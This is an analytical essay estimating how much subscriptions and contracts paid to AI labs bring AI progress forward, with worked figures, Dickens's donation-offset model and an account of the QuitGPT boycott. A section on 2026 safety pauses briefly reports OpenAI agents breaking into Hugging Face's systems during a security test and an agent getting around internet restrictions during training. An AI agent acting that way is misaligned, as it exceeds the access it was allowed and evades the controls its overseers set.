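An individual lab can still get more chips in a shortage by outbidding others. For example, imagine a chipmaker that can produce 100 racks this year, with 50 ordered by each of two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch. If Alder's customers spend more, it can offer a higher price and get 51 racks, leaving Birch with 49. The industry's total compute stays the same, and the chipmaker earns more.

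TSMC has to choose which customers get its limited advanced chipmaking capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that Nvidia and Apple still had most of it in September, but that TSMC had given more to Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit. Amazon rents compute to Anthropic, so demand from Claude's customers may be part of the reason, though Amazon has many other customers.

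The effect of moving chips between labs on timelines depends on which lab gets them. If Alder is ahead and will reach some dangerous level of capability first, moving a rack from Birch to Alder brings that date forward, and moving one the other way delays it. Paying a lab that is behind could therefore lengthen timelines during a shortage, at least until suppliers can make more chips. But labs also learn from each other's published work and hire each other's staff, so a discovery at Birch may soon help Alder.

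AI companies can also get more compute before anyone builds a new factory, by drawing supplies away from buyers outside AI. Memory makers have moved production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind that AI chips use. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that PC shipments would fall by 10.4% in 2026 and smartphone shipments by 8.4%, as memory and storage became more expensive. Extra spending on chatbot subscriptions may therefore lead some people to delay replacing their phones.

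### Over several years, demand builds factories

Suppliers respond to shortages by expanding. TSMC could package about 106,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a month in 2026 and aimed for 227,000 in 2027, according to industry estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much manufacturing equipment as it had first estimated, because demand for AI had grown. Some of the demand was also moving to other chipmakers and packaging companies (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*).

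Memory production takes longer to expand. SK Group's chairman said in March that the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand and that securing more would take at least four to five years. SK Hynix and Samsung have joined a South Korean plan to double the country's memory production within five years. AMD, which designs AI processors, used to plan capacity with its suppliers one or two years ahead and now plans three to five years ahead, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ talebi çip arzını aştı* (2026).

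Extra revenue in 2026 therefore probably adds more compute in 2029 than in 2027. It does this by leading suppliers to expect more demand, possibly too much. SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their peak by late October because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If spending does slow, factories already under construction will make compute cheaper for labs that are still buying.

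Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says investors are likely to pay for new compute in stages, checking how well the resulting products sell before paying for the next. But each larger stage takes longer to build, so compute grows more slowly even if customers keep paying.

### Can a lab buy progress without more researchers?

A lab with more chips still needs people who know which experiments to run. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, a lab that can't hire more scientists can make up for it by running more experiments. If they are poor substitutes, adding only chips soon helps very little, and adding only researchers soon leaves them without enough compute for their experiments.

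Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the price of compute relative to labour to study whether more researchers can make up for limited compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One problem is that researchers may need larger experiments as models get larger, so the amount of compute that was enough for one scientist in 2023 may not be enough in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but no lab has published answers to these questions.

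AI agents may make the distinction less important, because when agents write code and run experiments, a lab can buy some of its research labour by paying for compute. By late August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using about $600 worth of coding agents a day, according to a chart that Willison reproduces. The chart doesn't show how much the agents sped up research.

Agents may also be best at the easier parts of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it quickly picks those apples and people still have to pick the rest. If agents are limited in the same way, labs would get a burst of progress from their first large purchase of agent time and much less from the next.

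### Product work may feed research

Customers want reliable apps, billing and technical support. An engineer who works on these isn't working on the next model, so paying customers might slow research by diverting staff. No lab publishes how it divides its staff between products and research. Total staff numbers are little help, because a lab with more revenue can also hire more people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff at frontier labs grows two- to threefold a year.

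Coding tools are the main exception to the idea that products compete with research, because AI researchers write a lot of code. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. When Anthropic improves Claude Code for customers, it also improves a tool its own researchers use.

Labs would probably have built coding agents for their own use anyway, but customers gave them a reason to put more money and staff into the work. A dollar spent on a coding tool may therefore speed up AI research more than a dollar spent on a writing assistant, even if the lab keeps the same amount of each. Nobody has measured how much more. The effect would be smaller if agents became very good at optimising code but improved slowly at other tasks, such as deciding which problems are worth studying.

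### When AI speeds up AI research

Better models help researchers build better models, so a small initial gain can lead to further progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute.

The paper's own rough estimate is that productivity grows 9% with each point on the index. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, and 9% growth per point compounds to roughly a factor of four over 16 points. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's writers call the calibration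 "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Even feedback below 15% increases the effect of a lasting payment. At 9%, one extra point of capability improves research enough to add about 0.59 of a point later. That adds another 0.34, and so on, until the total reaches about 2.4 points. This raises the estimated effect of a 1% rise in spending on training compute from 1.6 days to 3.8 days.

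The same multiplication turns 3.1 days into 7.6, which can't be right, because the estimate would be only 6.4 days even if spending explained all progress. Either the feedback is weaker than 9%, or the index does not yet fully reflect it. Daniel of the AI Futures Project, one of the forecasters in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimates that coding is currently sped up by a factor of two. With that figure, each initial point becomes 1.4 points, and the estimates become 2.2 and 4.4 days. A lasting 1% rise in the industry's compute therefore seems to bring each level forward by about two to four days. This range would be wider if it included possible errors in α.

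A lab could pass the 15% threshold without anyone noticing at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a series of development cycles and finds that improvements can start to compound before progress visibly accelerates. Progress can also be fast when improvements aren't compounding.

If AI systems did start to drive their own progress, a small early payment could have a huge effect on how capable AI is on a given day without necessarily making it reach each level much earlier. Suppose progress depends only on how capable the systems already are, and a payment has put them three days ahead. They then follow the same path as they would have without the payment, three days earlier. The gap in capability between the two paths grows as progress speeds up, but the lead stays at three days.

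### Revenue can cause progress or merely measure it

Some forecasts of AI progress include revenue. Whether this is evidence that customers speed up progress depends on what the forecasters use revenue for.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, a lab spends the revenue on more chips and data, and these produce better models. They write that such effects are "self-evidently already occurring", but they leave this loop out of their 15% estimate. They add that labs' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. That is still true of OpenAI, but no longer of Anthropic's operating costs.

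The AI Futures Project uses revenue as an indicator to predict when AI will become an "Automated Coder", but doesn't assume that the revenue pays for anything. AI reaches this level when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters found that the leading company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. They extend this trend and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built such a system.

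Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute also adds 15 points, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that ten times the revenue produces 15 points of progress. Revenue can rise with model quality without causing it. If a lab doubled its revenue with an advertising campaign and gave the money to shareholders, its models would be no better.

Revenue isn't a very accurate indicator either. If the index rises by 15 points a year, the trend implies that revenue should grow by a factor of about 1.8 each quarter. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's took a year to triple. The AI Futures Project gives the method less weight than its estimates of how much AI helps programmers. A commenter on its blog also pointed out that competition could keep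 revenue low however capable the models became.

### Extra money may arrive too late

All these estimates assume the money has time to become working compute, which usually takes a year or more. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If AI research does start to accelerate in 2027, chips that arrive in 2028 can't make the acceleration start sooner.

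People who expect the first dangerous AI systems in the 2030s therefore have more reason to worry that a new subscription will hasten them than people with shorter timelines do, because suppliers will have had time to build the factories. On shorter timelines, the worry applies mainly to money that a lab can spend at once, such as on short-notice rentals.

### In 2026, safety decisions also set the pace

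OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 for reasons unrelated to money. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.) *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

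The Press Trust of India reported that, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

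Under the estimates without feedback, a lab that stopped all its research for two weeks would lose as much time as it gains from a lasting increase of about 4% to 9% in its compute. The real pauses probably delayed the frontier by less than two weeks, because they covered only some training and competitors kept working. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly at the time, but it couldn't make restarting safe by spending that money.

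Customers could still affect how long such pauses last. A lab loses sales when its next model is late, which gives it a reason to restart early. It could also restart sooner by using its revenue to build better safeguards.

Governments could further weaken the link between customers' payments and research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models during a mandatory pause. Customers' payments would then not speed up research until the pause ended, although companies could save the money or order more chips for afterwards.

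## Worked estimates for a subscriber, a company and all paying users

Converting a payment into a number of days requires a total to compare it with. The easiest to find is the combined capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. After first-quarter earnings, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, so G in the time formula is 1.77.

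The total has hardly changed since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the figures the four companies gave investors after the third quarter and gets $720 billion to $740 billion, with a midpoint of $730 billion.

### What the $730 billion gets wrong

Some of the $730 billion has nothing to do with frontier AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, but only $51.1 billion of that went to its cloud business, which also runs ordinary websites and company databases. The $730 billion also covers both the computers that serve AI customers and those used for research. Including all this spending overstates the total and so understates a customer's share of it.

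The total also leaves out some companies that build frontier AI or its data centres, including Oracle, the Chinese labs and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026. The salaries of researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are not counted either.

Another approach is to count what the labs spend. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI expected its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. Adding the $45 billion it expected to burn gives $80 billion of spending. Anthropic's operating costs were $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and would reach $52 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matched the third. Together the two labs would spend about $132 billion,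 roughly 2.8 times as much as in 2025.

The $132 billion is more relevant to someone worried about timelines, but it omits Google, Meta and xAI. Adding it to the $730 billion would count many of the same computers twice, because much of the $132 billion is rent for data centres that the cloud companies built.

### Three payments

Suppose that every extra dollar paid to a lab adds exactly one dollar to the $730 billion, and that progress depends only on spending. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, so the calculation is:

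- $240 / $730 billion = 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the fraction by which spending rises (ε)
- ln(1.77) = 0.571
- 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.571 = 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ years, or 0.018 seconds

The same steps work for a company that spends $1 million a year and for 50 million people who each pay $240.

| Who pays | Yearly payment | Share of $730 billion | How much earlier AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subscriber | $240 | 0.000000033% | 0.018 seconds |
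| A company | $1 million | 0.00014% | 76 seconds |
| 50 million ChatGPT subscribers | $12 billion | 1.6% | 10.4 days |

The 0.018 seconds is an average, like the $240 worth of chips in the example of the $3 million racks.

The company in the second row is a large customer but not a rare one. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, and that about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. A customer that pays $10 million has an effect of nearly 13 minutes. Together, these 1,900 customers paid at least $4.15 billion, which has an effect of about three and a half days.

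The 50 million in the last row is OpenAI's own count from February 2026 and is out of date. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a figure of more than 100 million in December. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) explains that the December figure combines consumers and business users, while the February figure covered only consumers. OpenAI had another 9 million business users in February, so the like-for-like increase was from about 59 million to more than 100 million.

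If consumers paid half of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue, their $18 billion would bring each level of capability forward by about 16 days. OpenAI expected $36 billion from all sources that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, and business customers accounted for a large and growing part of it. Multiplying 100 million subscribers by $240 gives $24 billion and about 21 days, which is too high given that revenue and because many subscribers joined during the year or pay for the $8 plan.

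### A flat fee loses its share

All these figures assume that a payment stays the same fraction of total spending every year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027. If they do, a $240 subscription would have to rise to $329 to stay the same fraction.

Most subscribers' payments won't grow like that. Suppose instead that someone pays $240 every year, that industry spending keeps growing by 77% a year, and that progress depends on the total ever spent. The subscriber's payments then put AI 0.008 seconds ahead by the end of 2026 and 0.009 seconds ahead by the end of 2027, about half the 0.018 seconds in the table. The lead then shrinks to 0.004 seconds by the end of 2030, because the industry's total grows faster than the subscriber's.

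For a company that pays by use, an estimate based on its first bill can instead be too low. Anthropic's larger customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. If the company's bill rose from $1 million to $9 million while industry spending rose to $1 trillion, and the company then kept its new share, its effect on timelines would rise from 76 seconds to about eight minutes. A manager deciding whether to adopt an AI tool would therefore get a better estimate from the bill they expect in two or three years.

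### If a dollar adds more or less than a dollar

The estimates so far assume a spending multiplier of 1. They scale in proportion to the multiplier, except that those for the largest payments grow slightly less than proportionally because of the logarithm.

| Spending multiplier | $240 a year | $1 million a year | $12 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 0.7 | 0.013 seconds | 53 seconds | 7 days |
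| 1 | 0.018 seconds | 76 seconds | 10 days |
| 7 | 0.13 seconds | 9 minutes | 70 days |

The multiplier is 0 if a lab already has all the money it can use and can't get more chips. Something like this happened to Microsoft, which Fitzgerald reports cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. But Microsoft will presumably pay for that capacity when it arrives, so a shortage probably lowers the multiplier for a year or two rather than keeping it at 0.

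If a dollar of yearly revenue raises a lab's valuation by $7 and the lab then sells 10% of itself, the multiplier is 0.7, not counting the dollar the customer paid. A multiplier of 7 would require the valuation to rise by $35 and the lab to sell 20% of itself. A realistic rise is $4 to $8, and Anthropic has sold stakes of 6% to 8%, so a multiplier of 7 seems much too high for an ordinary subscription.

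The lab has $18.50 left from every $20 that Nora, a light user, pays, so the direct part of her multiplier is about 0.9. If her payments also bring in 30 to 60 cents of new capital per dollar, her total is between 1.2 and 1.5. Felix runs agents most evenings and costs the lab $10 a month more than he pays, so his direct part is minus 0.5. Investors' money roughly offsets that, so his multiplier is close to 0. These figures assume the lab spends everything it receives, which Anthropic was not doing in 2026, when it held a very large cash balance.

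Someone who pays Google for Gemini has more reason to think the money will go into AI than they did a year earlier. In the first nine months of 2025, Alphabet and Meta returned over $66 billion to shareholders by buying back shares. In the same months of 2026, they spent nothing on buybacks, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. The four big companies' investment rose by 93% and used up nearly all the cash their operations produced. An extra dollar of Google's revenue is now less likely to go to shareholders, though it might only reduce Google's borrowing by a dollar.

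The multiplier may also be different for all ChatGPT subscribers together than for one of them. Investors wouldn't notice one cancellation, but if 50 million people cancelled, OpenAI would probably find it very hard to raise money, and lenders might refuse to finance its data centres. Spending could then fall by several times the $12 billion in lost fees. But some of those customers and investors would move to competitors, so the effect on the whole industry is hard to predict. The 10-day estimate, the only one of the three main estimates that sounds large, is therefore the least certain.

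### Which input matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for a subscriber who pays $240 a year. The starting estimate is 0.018 seconds.

| Assumption changed | New value | Effect of $240 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending multiplier of 1 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 0.13 seconds |
| $730 billion of spending, growing 77% | $132 billion by two labs, growing 2.8-fold | 0.055 seconds |
| SpaceX left out | SpaceX's $88.1 billion included | 0.016 seconds |
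| Growth of 77% | 37% | 0.033 seconds |
| Growth of 77% | 93% | 0.016 seconds |
| Spending explains all progress | A lasting 1% rise saves two to four days | 0.006 to 0.011 seconds |
| Extra money doesn't raise prices | Half of it goes on higher prices | 0.009 seconds |
| Payment keeps its share | Payment stays at $240 | 0.009 seconds at most |

The multiplier changes the estimate most. It can reduce the effect to nothing or make it seven times as large. The choice of total changes the effect by a factor of three, and everything else changes it by about three or less. Better data about how labs respond to revenue would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of data centres.

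Still, one subscription has little effect under any of these choices. Combining a multiplier of 7 with the smaller total of $132 billion gives an estimate of 0.39 seconds.

The three payments have smaller effects under the more realistic estimate that a lasting 1% rise brings AI forward by two to four days. The subscriber then brings AI forward by about a hundredth of a second, the company by 24 to 47 seconds, and ChatGPT's consumers, if they pay $18 billion, by five to ten days.

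### Dickens's estimate in dollars

In October 2025, Michael Dickens published a different kind of estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked how much someone would have to donate to AI safety organisations to cancel the harm of one dollar spent on a chatbot subscription. His model doesn't need to know how many seconds a dollar saves or how dangerous AI is. It asks what fraction of AI companies' total spending the dollar causes, then charges the customer that fraction of the cost of cancelling all the harm:

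**donation per dollar = valuation multiple × share of valuation raised × cost of offsetting all harm / total AI company spending**

The ratio of valuation to revenue was hard to choose. Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at 36 times its revenue, but Dickens used 7, a typical multiple for a startup, as his middle value. He attributed the rest of Anthropic's multiple to hopes for future products. He assumed that companies raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation.

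To estimate total spending in 2026, he added up what Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised in 2025 ($13 billion, $40 billion and perhaps $10 billion). He assumed that these three accounted for half of the industry's spending and that the money would last 18 months. His stated result is $66 billion. The method he describes gives $84 billion, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

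The weakest input is the cost of offsetting all the harm, as Dickens acknowledges. He estimated that people working on AI safety spend $30 million to $100 million a year, and guessed that 10 to 100 times that amount would cancel the harm AI companies do. He calls the assumption that money alone could make AI safe "clearly false", and uses it only because he needs a number for the model.

With the midpoints of these ranges, the steps are:

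- 7 × 12.5% = $0.875 of extra spending per dollar of revenue
- $65 million × 55 = about $3.6 billion to offset all the harm
- $0.875 × $3.6 billion / $66 billion = about 5 cents

So a customer would have to donate about 5 cents for every dollar they pay, using the midpoints of Dickens's ranges. Dickens combined thousands of random draws from the ranges, which gave a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents. At the mean, a customer with a $20 monthly subscription would have to donate about $17 a month.

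### Why the mean is 14 times the median

A few huge results raise the mean a great deal but hardly change the median, which is the middle result. If 90 of 100 draws came to 6 cents and the other 10 to $8.16, the median would be 6 cents and the mean 87 cents.

Multiplying uncertain numbers tends to produce results like this. A draw that combines a high multiple, a large share sale and a high offsetting cost gives a very large product, and draws where all three are low don't balance it because the product can't go below zero.

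Someone who wants to cancel the harm they expect to cause should in principle use the mean, because a small chance of doing a lot of harm still counts. But the mean depends on the most extreme draws, which have the least evidence behind them. Even a multiple of 36 and the top of every range Dickens describes give $1.09, so some of his draws must have gone far beyond those values for the mean to be as high as 87 cents. The 87 cents therefore comes mainly from how much probability the model gives to extreme cases.

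An earlier LessWrong post, *donation offsets for chatgpt plus subscriptions*, did not estimate the harm. Its author planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over two years and to give the same amount to two organisations that work on AI risk. When someone asked why the ratio should be one to one, the author said there was no principled reason except that it was an obvious number to settle on, and doubted that rough estimates of the harm would be much use. Dickens did estimate the harm, but he also chose a dollar per dollar, because it was a round number close to 87 cents. Using his median estimate, the donation would have been $14 a year instead of $240.

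### Dickens's model with 2026 spending

OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course to spend about $132 billion in 2026, twice what Dickens had forecast for the whole industry. With his other inputs unchanged, this halves his results, and counting more companies would lower them further.

| Spending counted | Total in 2026 | Mean donation per dollar | Median donation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's forecast for the industry | $66 billion | $0.87 | $0.06 |
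| OpenAI and Anthropic | $132 billion | $0.44 | $0.03 |
| The industry, if those two account for half | $264 billion | $0.22 | $0.015 |
| Capital spending by four big companies | $730 billion | $0.08 | $0.005 |

The third row is the closest to Dickens's own method, although his half included xAI.

These lower figures may be underestimates. Dickens based the cost of offsetting the harm on what safety organisations spend, so it stays the same when AI companies spend more. But if companies spend four times as much, they may also create more danger, which may cost more to offset. If that cost also rises fourfold, the mean returns to 87 cents. The update lowers the answer only if the danger grows more slowly than the spending.

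His first two inputs look reasonable given Anthropic's accounts. A marginal multiple of 4 to 8 for an ordinary subscriber is close to his 7, and the 6% to 8% stake Anthropic sold in each round is near the bottom of his range. But his model counts only the money that a payment attracts from investors, not the payment itself. Anthropic kept about 66 cents of the average dollar after paying for customer usage, partner fees and marketing. Adding this to the 30 to 60 cents from investors gives a multiplier of about 1.1. With that multiplier, two labs' spending of $132 billion and the same $3.6 billion offsetting cost, the donation comes to 3 cents per dollar, or about $7 a year for a $20-a-month subscription.

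The $7 figure is no more reliable than the $3.6 billion estimate used to calculate it. If cancelling the harm would instead cost $36 billion a year, the subscriber would owe $70. If no amount of money could cancel it, the model can't be used to calculate what the subscriber owes.

### Common errors

The estimates people post online usually contain one of a few errors, some large enough to change the answer severalfold.

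Treating a run rate as a year's revenue can overstate how much customers speed up AI. OpenAI's run rate was nearly $50 billion in autumn 2026, but it expected revenue of about $36 billion for the whole year. With a multiplier of 1, all of OpenAI's customers together bring AI forward by 42 days if the calculation uses the run rate, and by 31 days if it uses the expected revenue.

An estimate can also easily count the same dollar twice, as both sales and capital. Suppose a lab plans to raise $100 million for a data centre, and its customers then pay it an unexpected $10 million. If it raises only $90 million from investors and builds the same data centre, it still spends $100 million, but adding the customers' money to the original plan would give $110 million. Circular deals between labs and their suppliers can lead to the same mistake. Adding up Google's investment in Anthropic, Anthropic's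 rent to Google and Google's spending on chips exaggerates how much computing power anyone has bought.

Using the average investment raised per dollar of revenue to estimate the effect of one more dollar overstates how much investors add. In November, Anthropic raised $1.73 per dollar of annualized revenue, which is about three to six times the 30 to 60 cents of investment that one more dollar from a subscriber probably brings in.

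Many estimates ignore what happens at rival labs. If a company moves a $1 million contract from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic gains 76 seconds but OpenAI loses a similar amount, so the date may hardly change. The same thing happens when a lab uses extra revenue to outbid a competitor for scarce chips. If 60 cents of each extra dollar only takes chips away from other AI labs, the effect of a new $1 million contract falls from 76 seconds to 30.

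Growth rates are misleading when the two totals cover different companies. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about 37% more than the bank's 2026 figure of $851 billion. Dividing the 2027 estimate by the $730 billion total for four companies would give growth of 59%, but the bank was evidently counting more than those four. A subscriber who keeps the same share of spending saves 0.033 seconds at 37% growth, compared with 0.022 at 59%.

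## Cancelling, switching provider and offsetting

A subscriber who cancels a $20 plan and uses nothing in its place delays AI by about a hundredth of a second. But many people who leave one chatbot start paying for another, and some people worried about AI keep their subscription and donate to safety work. The effect of either choice depends mostly on where the money goes.

### The call to cancel in May 2024

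In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which it had set up to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It had promised the team 20% of its compute. Several of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff had already left or were leaving.

An Effective Altruism Forum user responded by cancelling their ChatGPT subscription and asking others to do the same. They wrote that paying had been debatable until then but was now unjustifiable, because OpenAI was still at the frontier and no longer seemed to care about safety. The user also asked people to stop using the free version, since their data might be worth more to OpenAI than $20.

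One commenter argued, as others have, that the $20 from a subscription matters less than showing investors that OpenAI can make money from its models. Another commenter pointed out that thousands of people who supply the things we buy have subscriptions too, so someone who cancels still funds OpenAI indirectly. That is true, but it doesn't reduce the effect of cancelling one's own plan.

The user who made the appeal switched from OpenAI to a Claude subscription, so they were still paying for AI. They chose Claude because they trusted Anthropic much more, and said they would leave Anthropic too if it disappointed them.

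### QuitGPT was about politics

A much larger campaign, QuitGPT, began in late January 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the organisers as dozens of left-leaning people in their teens and twenties. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund that supports Donald Trump, and that the American immigration agency ICE used a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants.

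The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

The campaign's main demands were political, although its website also has a long list of other complaints, including adverts in ChatGPT, the environmental effects of data centres and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Under the heading "Stop Buying Elections", QuitGPT says it will end the boycott if OpenAI's executives commit to making no more political donations. If they had agreed, the campaign could have claimed success without delaying any model.

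The boycott could still affect timelines through politics. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman promotes the boycott and writes that OpenAI helped launch a $125 million fund to oppose politicians who want to regulate AI. If the boycott weakened that fund, the resulting laws might slow AI more than the lost subscriptions would. There is no sign yet that this has happened.

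### What the counter counted

In mid-February, the organisers said more than 17,000 people had signed a pledge on the website saying they had cancelled ChatGPT or would, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. On March 2, *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported the campaign's figure of more than 1.5 million people who had "taken action". A few days later, KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported 2.5 million, and the figure had reached four million by June.

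The number rose so fast partly because it included people who had only shared the campaign on social media, according to a footnote on QuitGPT's site. Visitors who signed up could tick several boxes, only one of which was for having cancelled a subscription. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, in Tom's Guide, reports that by June the total also included estimates from app data. The total could therefore include people who had never paid for ChatGPT and miss people who cancelled without telling the campaign.

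On the simple estimate, each person who cancelled a $20 plan and used nothing else would have delayed AI by 0.018 seconds. The total delay would have been about five minutes if all 17,000 people in the February figure had done so, and about 20 hours if all four million had. The number of cancellations is unknown but was almost certainly far below four million.

### App data and receipts

The most widely repeated independent figure is that American users' removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, took it from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. The share of users who left could still be small. If one user in 1,000 removed the app on Friday, about four in 1,000 did so on Saturday. Removing the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and most people with the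 app had never paid for it.

ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday and by another 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. On Monday, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, though ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

The surge in uninstalls seems to have faded within weeks. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites*, also citing Sensor Tower, reports that uninstalls were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April. ChatGPT had nearly twice as many weekly users as a year earlier, so user growth might account for much of the April increase.

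People had started using other chatbots well before the boycott. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, reports that ChatGPT's share of the American app market fell from 69% in January 2025 to 45% a year later. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading apps rose from about 4% to 10% in March, while ChatGPT's fell below 40% for the first time. Total use of the seven apps grew by 5% that month and was 22% higher than in September, even though ChatGPT had lost users over those six months.

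The boycott's contribution to Claude's growth is hard to estimate. Epoch AI surveyed American adults three times between early March and early April, and the share who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% to 4.3%. That increase amounts to a few dozen people in the samples, and Epoch AI didn't ask respondents why they used Claude. The Free Press Journal (2026) attributes the growth in Claude's paying customers to new products as well as the dispute with the Pentagon, and the number of customers was already rising steeply between January and February.

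Receipts are more useful here because they record payments. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, after the height of the boycott, about 80% were still paying. The firm may have missed some cancellations, which would make the true share lower. There is also no figure for an ordinary six months, so it is unclear how many of the other 20% left in protest.

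### Did OpenAI lose money or change its plans?

Alberto estimated that a much larger boycott, in which ten million users left and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, would cost OpenAI $10 million a month. That is $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue OpenAI was aiming for in 2026. If none of those users switched to a rival, the boycott would delay AI by about two and a half hours.

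OpenAI's revenue kept growing after the boycott. e15's *Za ChatGPT platí už 100 milionů lidí. Ztráta OpenAI přesto dál roste* reports that revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter and about 50% in the third. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but OpenAI ended the year with more paying customers than it had at the start.

Other problems cost OpenAI more. In April, The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and business sales, and that some subscribers had left. According to the report, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was worried that the company might be unable to pay for future compute if revenue grew too slowly. Friar and chief executive Sam Altman called the report ridiculous and said they agreed on buying as much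 compute as they could.

If the report was right, it is some of the best evidence that lost sales could lead a lab to order less compute. But most of the lost sales it describes went to a competitor that was also ordering compute.

A disappointing model did more damage to OpenAI's revenue later in the year. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast, largely because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2. The gap is about $12 billion a year, equal to the revenue from 50 million subscriptions at $20 a month. OpenAI still had around $750 billion of compute commitments.

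### Lost sales and damaged reputation

Boycotts can also work by making a company look bad. Brayden King, a sociologist who studied boycotts of American companies, found that press attention was a better predictor of whether a company would give in than the number of people taking part. Dana Fisher, another sociologist, told MIT Technology Review that a small wave of cancellations rarely changes a company's behaviour, but a large enough one can put pressure on it.

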